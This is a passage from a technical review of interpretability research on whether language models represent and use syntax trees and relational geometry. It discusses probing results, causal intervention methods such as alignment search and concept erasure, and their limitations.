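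Agarwal and colleagues distrust the result for anaphor agreement. The control probe had learned only about word meanings, yet it predicted accuracy on irregular word forms just as well (adjusted *R*² 0.299), so a single good fit is weak evidence of a connection. The anaphor result is more credible because it survived a correction for multiple tests and including the control left the slope almost unchanged. But the head-word probe's scores showed no relationship with accuracy on anaphor agreement (adjusted *R*² 0.005). The structural and orthogonal probes had very similar scores across models, so their agreement hardly counts as two separate findings.

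### How much a null result can rule out

An adjusted *R*² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With only 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 less than half the time. These figures are optimistic because they treat the models as independent, while several are different sizes of the same model trained on the same data.

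The models may also have behaved too similarly. Agarwal and colleagues note that BLiMP accuracy didn't vary enough for the head-word probe to predict it. Graichen and colleagues found larger differences among the published BLiMP scores they reviewed, which averaged 72%. Models that did well on one phenomenon also tended to do well on the others, so the benchmark seems to measure a stable ability. A probe would have a better chance of predicting BLiMP accuracy in a sample with more weak models.

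Pooling all 32 models could also hide a relationship between probe scores and grammatical behaviour that holds within each type of model. This could happen if models that use the words on both sides of a given word get higher probe scores, as BERT-large did compared with Llama 2.

The study nevertheless shows that probe scores are of limited use for predicting grammatical behaviour. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the slope, ten more points of UUAS would go with only about three more points of BLiMP accuracy. The direction of the correlation also varied between phenomena. For the structural probe, it was about 0.45 for binding (which noun a word like "herself" can refer to) and about −0.46 for ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies), though neither was significant after correction. It is hard to see why better trees would help with one and hurt the other. Agarwal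 and colleagues' conclusion that probing does "not at all" predict behaviour is too strong, but a probe score is not a substitute for testing a model's grammar.

### One link can decide a pair

Most BLiMP pairs can be judged without a whole tree. "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" has six links, and only the one between "prints" and "aggravate" determines the form of the verb. A probe that links "aggravate" to "vase" instead still recovers five of the six, a UUAS of 83%. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes often make this kind of mistake. "Many girls insulted themselves" requires no links, because a model only has to detect that the one earlier noun is plural. This is another reason to doubt that trees explain the fit for anaphor agreement.

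Agarwal and colleagues therefore also checked the critical link by itself in four difficult suites. Two had a distracting noun before the verb, and the other two had a question word that is the object of a later verb, as "what" is in "I know what the cat chased". For each sentence pair, they recorded whether the structural probe found the link and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. In three of the suites, the probe and the model were either both right or both wrong on 40 to 60% of pairs for most models.

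The choice of grammar limited which sentences the team could use. Universal Dependencies attaches a subject to the main verb, but in "the plays have alarmed Nina", the auxiliary "have" agrees with the subject. After excluding such cases, the team had only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement suites.

A low match rate shows that the model's correct judgements don't always coincide with the probe recovering the link. But it doesn't measure how strongly the two are related, because it also depends on how often each occurs. Suppose a probe recovers the link in 90% of sentences and the model judges 50% of pairs correctly. The two would match in 50% of pairs if they were unrelated, and in only 60% even if the model misjudged every pair where the probe missed the link. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe finds the link with its accuracy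 on pairs where the probe misses it.

The team did make a similar comparison with whole trees, comparing the UUAS of sentences from correctly and incorrectly judged pairs for each model and suite. At least five models had significantly higher UUAS for the pairs they judged correctly in only 8 of the 67 suites. But sentences in a suite come from the same templates, so their trees may differ too little for this test to detect much.

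The probe and the benchmark also measure the model at different moments. A left-to-right model assigns a probability to "aggravate" using the activation at "vase", before the verb enters its input. The probe then tests for a link that involves the activation at "aggravate", which the model computes afterwards, so that link can't have influenced the choice of verb. The same problem affects models that use context on both sides of a word, because they predict the verb while it is hidden but the probe uses activations from the full sentence. A better-matched probe would test for the subject, or its number, in the activations before the verb.

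*Derivational Probing* illustrates two agreement errors that linking the verb to the wrong noun can't explain. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", BERT-base preferred "avoids". BERT-large's error was also in a sentence with two plural nouns, so in both cases a link to the wrong noun would still have produced the right verb form.

### Readable without being decisive

The regression compares different models, but whether a model uses its tree depends on what happens inside that model. Suppose all 32 models relied on their trees equally, but some stored them along a curved surface or spread them over several layers. A linear probe on a single layer would give those models lower scores even if their grammar was just as good. A model may also need a tree only accurate enough to tell the subject from other nouns, in which case a more accurate tree would not change its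 behaviour.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't have proved that the models use the structure the probe finds. Better-trained models could improve in both probe scores and grammatical behaviour for separate reasons, which is why the control probe was needed.

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an intervention. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026), disabling the 1% of units that responded most to a syntactic phenomenon lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. However, the drop was no larger for phenomena whose units were more consistent across sentences.

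### What later studies found

In their review, Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies reported success about equally often for every phenomenon, while models' behaviour varied between phenomena. On BLiMP, the median model scored above 85% on each kind of agreement but below 75% on binding and quantifiers. They cite *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* in support of this mismatch. However, they recorded each probing study only as a success, a failure or mixed, so they could have missed large differences in probe accuracy between phenomena.

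Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the mismatch is partly due to how BLiMP measures behaviour. Both probe the activations for whether a sentence is grammatical overall, rather than for its syntax tree. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated acceptable from unacceptable BLiMP sentences better than sentence probability did. Its scores correlated only weakly with sentence probability (0.23 to 0.31). Probability did better on pairs that differed in plausibility but not grammar, so the probe wasn't just detecting implausible sentences. The comparison favours the probe, however, because it was trained to spot errors.

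Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe is the direction from the average activation for ungrammatical sentences to the average for grammatical ones. They fitted it to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP pairs. Its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of sentence probability to 6.9 points above, and it did relatively better in larger models. In a separate experiment, they fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so the probes weren't simply measuring probability.

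Li and Kim conclude that grammatical information in the activations doesn't always reach the output probabilities. If so, BLiMP accuracy underestimates what some models encode, which would weaken any correlation with probe scores. But neither study shows that this information comes from a syntax tree. Li and Kim say this connection is untested and suggest checking whether dependency probes fail on the sentences that fall on the ungrammatical side.

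For relations of meaning, polar geometry reportedly correlates with question answering. For grammar, the closest match between what a probe reads and what a model must do comes from *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, in which Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Pythia-410M at 19 points during its training. One probe predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural from the activation just before it, so the probe could not read the number from the verb itself. Its score, corrected with a control task, rose fastest around step 297 of 143,000, while the model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement suites rose fastest around step 1,414. The verb's number thus seems to have become readable well before the model's choices reflected it.

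The true delay may be shorter. In every sentence used for the probe, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in number. A method that looked only at the last token before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, perhaps because a plural noun there often signals a singular verb. A control task with random labels can't correct for a general rule like this. The probe took about 1,000 steps to reach 93%, which is clearly above the shortcut's accuracy. Its early rise may therefore reflect the shortcut, and the subject's number may have become readable closer to when the model's behaviour improved.

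## Changing the activations and watching the grammar

In "The skater the officers love is happy", a probe can detect from BERT's activations that the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". To test whether BERT uses that information, a researcher runs the model up to some layer, changes an activation so that it marks the verb as inside the clause, and then runs the remaining layers. The words and the model's weights stay the same, so any change in the predicted verb must come from the edit. If BERT uses the clause boundary as English grammar requires, the edit should make "are" more likely, because a verb inside the clause would agree with "officers".

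The methods that researchers have tried since 2021 differ mainly in how they change one property and leave the rest alone.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment on BERT, with the verb hidden, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They trained a linear classifier to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, removed the direction it relied on, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until they had eight perpendicular directions. The same words appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. "Book", for example, is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, so the directions were unlikely to pick up singular and plural verb forms.

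Let each direction *w* have length 1 and point towards "inside", and let *h<sub>N</sub>* be the part of the activation *h* that lies outside all eight directions. The edit keeps *h<sub>N</sub>* and sets the sign of everything else:

$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm 4 \sum_{w} |w \cdot h| \, w$$

The plus version marks the verb as inside the clause, and the minus version marks it as outside. The factor of 4 exaggerates the edit and may push activations beyond their usual range, but other values gave similar results.

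When the two nouns differed in number, BERT-base gave the wrong verb form a probability of about 8% before any edit. Editing the activations to mark the verb as inside the relative clause raised this by up to 14 percentage points. Marking it as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, since it was already low. In sentences where the wrong form had initially been more probable than the right one, the same edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points. Neither edit made a significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and edits along random directions did not reproduce the pattern.

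A classifier could detect clause boundaries in every layer, but the edits worked as predicted only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8 of 12. This is good evidence that decodable information can go unused. It isn't conclusive for the early layers, because the team edited only the hidden verb's activation, and later layers could have restored the boundary using information from the other words.

The study also bears on abstraction, because directions learned from one type of relative clause affected agreement in the other types, though less strongly. Correcting the boundary made correct verbs more likely, but completing the error test would also require showing that BERT had encoded the boundary wrongly in the sentences it got wrong.

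### Changing the tree through a probe

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tried to change a whole syntax tree. They used sentences with two valid analyses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

They started with BERT-large's ordinary activations and a probe trained to predict tree distances. For each of the two trees, they repeatedly adjusted the activations, but not the probe, until the probe's error for that tree stopped falling. They then passed the edited activations through the remaining layers and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

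When the probe was a three-layer neural network, edits towards the plural tree in layers 6 to 14, among others, made plural verbs more likely. Similar edits to BERT's activations for "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran" shifted its predictions between adverbs such as "suddenly" and new subjects such as "she". Edits made with Hewitt and Manning's linear distance probe had weaker effects, and those made with their depth probe had no consistent effect. Only depth shows which of two linked words is the head, so the experiment suggests that BERT uses something like the links in a tree, but not that it uses their direction.

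The same method largely failed on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. One test paired the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" with the question "Who was desperate?" The edits gave the sentence the intended tree, according to the probe, but had little effect on the answer. Either this model didn't use the tree or it used another copy that the probe had missed.

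*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes a way to reach such copies. It trains a "dropout probe" with a random subset of each activation hidden, so the probe has to learn all the copies instead of depending on one. An edit made through this probe should then also change the copy the model uses.

These edits can also change more than syntax. With a linear probe, ordinary gradient steps would alter activations only within the probe's subspace. But Tucker and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately, so even their edits with linear probes could have changed activations outside that subspace.

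Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, made similar edits to GPT-2. After "Even though the band left the party", the band may have left the party, or "the party" may begin a new clause, as in "the party went on". GPT-2 can't revise its activations for "left" and "party" once it processes "went". A structural probe can still recover the right tree, because the activation for "party" is closer to the one for "went" than to the one for "left". The spanning tree therefore links "party" to "went" instead of "left".

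Eisape and colleagues wanted to edit the model's analysis of a sentence before the next word, so they trained probes to predict whether a parser would next link two words, and in which direction, or wait for more input. One probe calculated this step from structural distances and depths, and another used a small neural network. Edits made through the neural network probe made continuations that matched the edited analysis more likely. In layer 2 of GPT-2 small, the "went on" reading became about eight times as likely on average. Eisape and colleagues also report this increase as 3 nats, but that would be about twenty times. They describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

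Edits made through the geometric probe did not have the expected effect, so in both studies the edits that worked best came from non-linear probes. This only weakly supports the claim that models use linear distances, especially since a neural network probe has more freedom than a linear one to find edits that work for reasons other than syntax.

### Swapping one value between two sentences

Another approach takes the new value from a second sentence instead of from a probe's target. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) has 29 tasks built from pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

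Suppose the model is processing the singular sentence and has the activation *b* at some word and layer. In the plural sentence, the activation at the same place is *s*. The edit replaces the value of *b* along a direction *a* of length 1 with the value of *s*:

$$b' = b + \big((s-b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

If *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (2, 5) and *s* is (−1, 3), the result is (−1, 5). Only the value along *a* has changed. If that value encodes the subject's number, the model should now predict "are".

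Distributed alignment search finds *a* by training it to produce this outcome. It starts with a random direction, makes the swap in many sentence pairs and adjusts *a* to make the other sentence's continuation more likely, while the model's weights stay frozen. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this method. Roughly, we can describe a network as implementing a simpler algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

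Arora and colleagues measured how far a swap shifts the odds between the two continuations:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability before the swap and *p′* the probability after it. Suppose "is" starts at 90% and "are" at 10%, and the swap changes these to 20% and 80%. The odds ratio is 9 × 4 = 36. Its natural logarithm is about 3.6, and it would be 0 if the swap had no effect.

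They compared seven ways of choosing the direction in the Pythia models, including a linear probe trained to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. They also ran a control task that replaced "he" and "she" with arbitrary continuations, such as "dog" and "give". The last two columns show selectivity, the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control.

| Pythia model | Alignment search | Linear probe | Random direction | Selectivity, alignment search | Selectivity, probe |
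|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 0.05 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 0.03 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

(Selectivity can exceed the original effect because the control effect is sometimes negative.)

In the largest model, alignment search multiplied the odds by about 21,000 on average, compared with about 30 for the probe. But much of that advantage arose because alignment search can be trained to produce almost any continuation. In models with 160 million parameters or more, the probe was more selective. The probe's result is also better evidence that the model uses the direction found, because the probe was trained only to separate the activations of singular and plural subjects, not to change the output, and its direction still changes the verb.

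The swaps can also show where a model stores a feature. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but not if "The" replaces "No". In Pythia-1B, the direction for this contrast had its effect first at "that", then at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in the later ones. Early in training, the information moved directly from the first word to the end of the sentence, and the intermediate steps appeared later.

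### One direction for several constructions

Boguraev and colleagues used alignment search to study displaced phrases (filler-gap constructions). "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They trained a direction on such pairs at each position and layer of Pythia-1.4B, then tested it on 400 sentences from each construction.

The directions transferred even to constructions left out of the training. At every position in single-clause sentences, they transferred significantly better to these constructions than to two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other contrasted verbs such as "ran" and "liked", which also determine whether a full stop or "him" should follow, so a direction that only made full stops more likely would have transferred to it too.

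Directions from single-clause sentences transferred weakly to two-clause ones. They worked up to the first subject, but this was guaranteed because the sentences are identical up to there and Pythia processes text from left to right. The effect then dropped at the first verb, recovered slowly and was clearly above chance again at the final verb. So the model seems to encode the same dependency differently partway through a longer sentence, which is evidence against a fully abstract code.

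In *Filling in the Mechanisms* (April 2026), Desai and Nair asked how much text a model needs to develop a shared direction. They studied a model with GPT-2 small's design, trained on up to 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by about age 12. They compared questions ("What did the student read?") with topicalisation ("The book, the student read"), which is very rare in speech to children.

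| Direction trained on | Tested on | Effect after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.79 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.21 |

Transfer was stronger from the rare construction to the common one than in the other direction, contrary to what the researchers expected, but the difference disappeared with further training. As in the larger Pythia models, transfer was also stronger when the moved phrases were both animate or both inanimate.

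The effect was close to zero after 1 million words and about 3 after 10 million, and it rose above 8 only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months, and 10 million words is roughly what they have encountered between ages 2 and 5. Desai and Nair conclude that models of language acquisition need built-in biases towards linguistic structure.

The measure may explain part of the rise, because it depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a swap perfectly exchanges a model's preferences between the two sentences. If the model prefers the right continuation by 60% to 40% in each, the score is only 0.8, but at 99% to 1% it is 9.2. A model could therefore have the right mechanism early on and still get a low score because its predictions were uncertain. There is also no obvious way to compare an effect of 8 in a network with a toddler's response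 to a sentence.

### Directions shared between languages

The same method can test whether a model uses the same direction for agreement in Italian and English. In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues published *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, which applies this test to 15 languages in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters (mGPT, Tiny Aya and two versions of Llama 3.2). For example, they might learn a direction for number from "L'uomo vicino alla tavola è" and its plural, then use it to switch the model's prediction between "is" and "are" after "The man near the cabinet".

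The tests covered number agreement, the gender of pronouns ("Mary lied because she") and gaps left by objects ("I know what she saw"). Some tests couldn't be run in every language, since Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number. For all three phenomena, directions learned in one language had larger effects in other languages than on controls with ungrammatical continuations or different constructions.

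Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammars. In a regression, greater grammatical distance was associated with a smaller effect at all nine sentence positions tested, with coefficients from −0.32 to −1.04. Belonging to the same language family mattered less consistently. The languages that shared most with the others also tended to be the most similar to them overall, but these correlations involve only 7 to 13 languages.

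The directions might instead link words that are translations of each other. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues argue against this, noting that the directions also worked with continuations they hadn't been trained on and that transfer followed grammatical similarity. The second argument is weak because grammatically similar languages in the study also shared more tokens and more related words. Some transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, which share few tokens, and this is better evidence.

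### Erasing syntax

Researchers can also remove a feature instead of changing its value. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) did this in a test of recombination. They trained a small six-layer transformer from scratch because an existing language model's training data would already contain the combinations they wanted to test.

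In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). The model had to translate each sentence into Japanese or, in a separate task, turn it into a logical formula.

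The model was almost perfect on familiar structures. On modified indirect objects it got 47.0% of translations and 55.3% of formulas exactly right, and on modified subjects it got almost none. Kumon and Yanaka then trained a mask that switches off some of the weights, to find a part of the network that generalised better. The part they found scored over 91% on indirect objects in both tasks. But they trained the mask on sentences with the new structures, so some of this ability may come from the mask.

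Next they erased either phrase boundaries or each word's dependency label from every layer, using a method designed to stop a linear classifier from predicting the erased information better than a constant guess would. The network used syntactic information, since accuracy fell almost to zero in every case except when they erased dependency labels in the translation task.

Kumon and Yanaka then erased only the information about phrases modifying indirect objects. A network that relied on grammar alone should have failed on the new sentences, but accuracy fell much less than when all the syntactic information was erased. They conclude that the network had also learned a shortcut that didn't depend on these structures. In the subject test, erasing the information about modified direct objects improved accuracy, especially for formulas. This suggests that the network had associated such phrases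 too closely with the position where it learned them.

Their checks give some support to the claim that the erasure was selective. Accuracy on translating individual content words fell by 7 points in the worst case and hardly changed in most others. They also report that after the erasure, there were almost no sentences in which a linear probe labeled every word correctly. That is a weak check, because a probe could make one mistake in every sentence and still label most words correctly.

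### Effects produced by another route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an edit can change the output as predicted even if the model never uses the edited direction in normal operation. For example, activations might have two coordinates. The first differs between singular and plural sentences, but nothing later in the model responds to it. Changing the second would change the verb, but it is zero in both kinds of sentence.

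| Activation | Differs but has no effect | Has an effect but never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 |
| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Singular sentence after the swap | 0 | 1 |

The swap in the last row uses a diagonal direction that combines the two coordinates equally, so it converts the difference in the ineffective coordinate into a change in the effective one. The verb becomes plural and the direction appears to encode number, although the change went through a pathway that is normally inactive. Alignment search can select such a direction because it selects directions by whether they change the output.

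Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a task where a model must identify which of two people receives something. The direction was in the hidden units of a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that the problem is less likely in the activations passed between layers, where they found a direction that further experiments confirmed. CausalGym and the filler-gap studies edited activations of that kind, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. CausalGym's linear probe gives another reason for confidence, because it was not trained to change the output and so its training could not favour a dormant route.

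The other objection concerns what counts as a match between a network and an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, if every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation and map to another activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. Newman's objection to structural correspondence therefore also applies to interventions.

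Their experiments support this. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised language models matched an algorithm for the same two-person task on 100% of swaps. The algorithm also matched the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. The map's complexity still distinguished trained models from untrained ones, since trained models needed simpler maps.

Sutter and colleagues say the problem doesn't arise when the map has to be linear. The swaps in the syntax studies change a single linear direction, so the proof doesn't apply to them. However, a method restricted to linear maps can miss syntax that a model encodes non-linearly, and it can still produce false positives. Arora and colleagues found that alignment search had some effect even in an untrained model, so each result needs a control.

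### A direction is not a tree

Most of these experiments change a feature with two values, such as singular or plural, gap or no gap, or inside or outside a clause. A syntax tree could determine these values, but so could something simpler. In "The author near the senators", the activation at "senators" can carry the number of "author" forward to the verb. Swapping that activation shows that the verb depends on the stored number, but it doesn't show how the model had already selected "author" over "senators". The model might have identified the subject, or it might have taken the first noun, which is always correct in that template.

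Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Besides singular and plural, Arabic has a dual form for two of something. A direction learned from English might therefore transfer poorly to Arabic, but the method wouldn't identify the dual as part of the Arabic mechanism.

An edit to one link would be evidence for a tree only if it had several consequences at once. If an edit made "the boy and the dog" the subject of "falling", the verb should become plural, a later pronoun should be "they", and the model should answer "both" when asked who was falling. The edit should also leave unrelated links unchanged. Tucker and colleagues came closest by aiming for a complete tree, but they measured only the model's predictions for one missing word per sentence.

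None of these experiments edits the polar code for syntax. Tucker and colleagues changed distances and depths, and the swaps used directions fitted to a single contrast, not to the label of a link. Edits along polar directions for semantic relations and edits that exchange roles in an explicit formula are related, but they don't test this code either.

To test directly whether a model uses the polar code, a researcher could take the sentence "The cat chases the mouse", swap the subject and object directions within the polar probe's subspace while keeping the distances between words the same, and ask the model who did the chasing. If the model uses the code, it should answer "the mouse", and random edits of the same size should not have this effect. If it still answers "the cat", it might have recovered the original roles from word order.

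## The same geometry for relations of meaning

The experiments on grammar did not change the polar code. In 2026, Diego-Simón and colleagues changed activations along polar directions, but those directions represented relations of meaning, such as "left of" or "father of", in short descriptions the model had just read. If distance and direction encode those relations too, the polar pattern in syntax may be a general way of connecting items rather than something models develop specifically for grammar.

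### From a description to a graph

They generated small graphs in five domains and described each graph in English. The last column shows which domains they think a polar code in flat space can represent exactly.

| Domain | Example statement | Exact fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered variables | x is greater than z | Yes |
| Spatial layout | The ball is left of the plane | Yes |
| Social interactions | The pilot follows the teacher | Yes, for the graphs selected |
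| Family tree | Joseph is the father of James | No |
| Metro map | The mall is one stop after the lake on line A | No |

The descriptions mention only related pairs, so related names tend to be close together in the text. A probe could score well by using word distance, as syntactic probes partly do. To prevent this, the team put the statements in random order and chose at random between equivalent wordings, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". They also ended each description with a list of all the names in a fixed order ("Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?") and probed only the names in that list. The names' positions in the list don't depend on the graph, and a left-to-right model has processed the whole description by the time it reaches them.

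The probe differs slightly from the one for syntax. It only has to rank the distances correctly, not match their exact values, and it learns one label vector per relation together with the map. The team trained it on 30 graphs per domain, each described in 20 ways, and tested it on 50 new graphs.

### What the probe recovered

In Llama 3.1 8B, recovery was best around layers 12 to 15 of 32. The rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true distances was about 0.80, and the correlation for relation type was between 0.50 and 0.70. Both were near zero in a randomly initialised copy of the model. Metro maps had the lowest scores for relation type.

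The scores for type are better than they look, because the team's measure covers every pair of entities, and the correct value for a pair with no direct relation is zero. Suppose four variables lie one step apart on a line. The arrows from the first to the second and from the first to the third point in the same direction, but their correct values are 1 and 0. A perfect layout of *n* variables on such a line therefore scores only √(2/*n*), or about 0.71 for four variables and 0.58 for six.

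The measure itself therefore causes some of the decline on larger graphs. But for social interactions and metro maps, adding just two entities cut the type score by more than half, far more than this effect would produce.

About 32 dimensions gave most of the performance, and for ordered variables the type score peaked at two dimensions. Scores rose with training in OLMo-7B and with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe trained on the simple spatial descriptions performed well above chance on more natural text and on text in four languages.

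New wording for the relations, such as "underneath" for "below", lowered the scores modestly, and new names lowered them much more. The larger drop would be evidence against a fully general code, but the probe may have caused it. The probe's default map has about 2 million weights, and its 600 training descriptions per domain used only 13 names, so it could easily have learned peculiarities of those names.

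### Connections or coordinates

Diego-Simón and colleagues interpret the geometry as a way of binding entities together. For the flat domains, a simpler explanation is that the model stores only a position for each object and nothing about pairs. Suppose the activation for "ball" encodes the ball's row and column, and the activation for "plane" encodes the plane's. Subtracting one from the other would give the same vector for every pair in which one object is immediately left of the other, so the polar probe would still succeed.

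*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to decode the positions of described objects directly, and reports evidence that models use these positions. Ordered variables need only one coordinate. Family trees are a harder test because no set of coordinates captures them fully, though coordinates for a person's generation and gender would capture part of the structure.

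### Answering questions about the graph

To test whether the model uses this geometry, the team gave Llama 500 graphs and asked about one relation in each, for example which variable is immediately greater than *y*. The model tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe made larger errors about the type of relation. Errors about whether relations exist showed no such correlation. So the behavioural evidence supports the model's use of direction, which represents the type of relation, but not its use of distance, which represents whether a relation exists.

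In the steering test, they converted a label vector *p<sub>r</sub>* back into the model's own space and added it to the activation *h* of the correct entity, or subtracted it:

$$v = B^{+}p_r, \qquad h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

Here *α* sets the strength. The probe's map *B* discards most dimensions, so many vectors map to *p<sub>r</sub>*, and the pseudo-inverse *B*<sup>+</sup> gives the shortest of them. In the middle layers, adding the vector raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered that probability.

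The team shows the sizes of these effects only in plots. They compared the two signs with each other but not with a random direction. That control matters because a small push in almost any direction will raise a probability with one sign and lower it with the other. But a random direction would be as likely to have the opposite effect as the expected one, so the reliable match between sign and effect is some evidence that the label vectors are meaningful. We don't know how much stronger their effects are than those of random vectors.

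The result also fits poorly with the distance part of the code. If *x* is already one step above *y*, adding another "greater than" step puts it two steps away, where it should no longer count as *immediately* greater, yet its probability rose. The model may have become more likely to choose *x* because the added step marked *x* as greater in general. A more demanding test would move a wrong entity into the right place and check whether it becomes the answer.

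In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) did run the random control, but for a different code. They gave 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen3 models texts about where several people were born and now live. In a middle layer, the activation for each city encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, each assigned by order of introduction. Plotted in two dimensions, the cities formed a grid. Disturbing the activations within this subspace sharply reduced the accuracy of answers, while disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect. Changing the relation number in a question shifted the model's preference from the original answer towards the one in the neighbouring cell of the grid.

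In a grid like this, a shared number links a person to a city, so no fixed vector has to connect them. The statements came in random order, so order of introduction is unlikely to explain the polar results. But a model could hold both codes at once, so finding one usable geometry for described relations doesn't show that the model relies on it alone.

### Closeness from being mentioned together

The fixed list of names removes word distance as a cue, but co-occurrence remains one, because related entities appear together in a statement and unrelated ones never do. A model that blended each name's representation with those of the names mentioned beside it would bring related entities closer together without representing any relation.

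Blending may also explain a similar finding, whose cause is disputed. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models long sequences of unrelated words produced by a random walk on a hidden graph, such as a grid. As the sequence grew, the activations for the words came to mirror the graph. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, attributes this to attention heads that copy information from the previous word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour in the graph.

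Take three words in a row, *a*–*b*–*c*, with vectors of length 1 at right angles. Every pair starts at a squared distance of 2. Now add to each word the average of its neighbours:

$$a' = a + b, \qquad b' = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + c), \qquad c' = c + b$$

The squared distances from *a′* to *b′* and from *b′* to *c′* are now 0.5, but the squared distance from *a′* to *c′* is still 2. Arditi applied the same step to 16 random vectors and obtained a recognisable four-by-four grid. In Llama 3.1, disabling the 32 heads that attend most to the previous word disrupted the grid and cut the probability given to valid next words from about 90% to 30%. Disabling the 32 heads that look up what followed a word's earlier occurrence cut that probability to about 40% but left the grid intact.

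A geometry that arises as a by-product can still be useful. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication by Ransome on a personal blog, removed the three dimensions that held most of the grid. This lowered the probability of valid words from 89% to 70%, whereas removing three random dimensions made no difference.

A model that uses a geometry in one task may not use it in another. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on such walks. The models predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the prediction, even though the geometry was just as good. When they had to infer a rule such as "two steps down", they reached only about 40% accuracy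 on a four-by-four grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call the unused geometry "inert".

The descriptions in the polar study state each relation explicitly, which probably makes the relation easier to use. Blending also can't explain the label scores, because it doesn't distinguish "the ball is left of the plane" from "the ball is right of the plane". It could explain much of the 0.80 score for existence, which would fit the finding that errors in distance don't predict wrong answers. Adding statements that mention two entities without relating them would test whether it does.

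### Why some graphs do not fit

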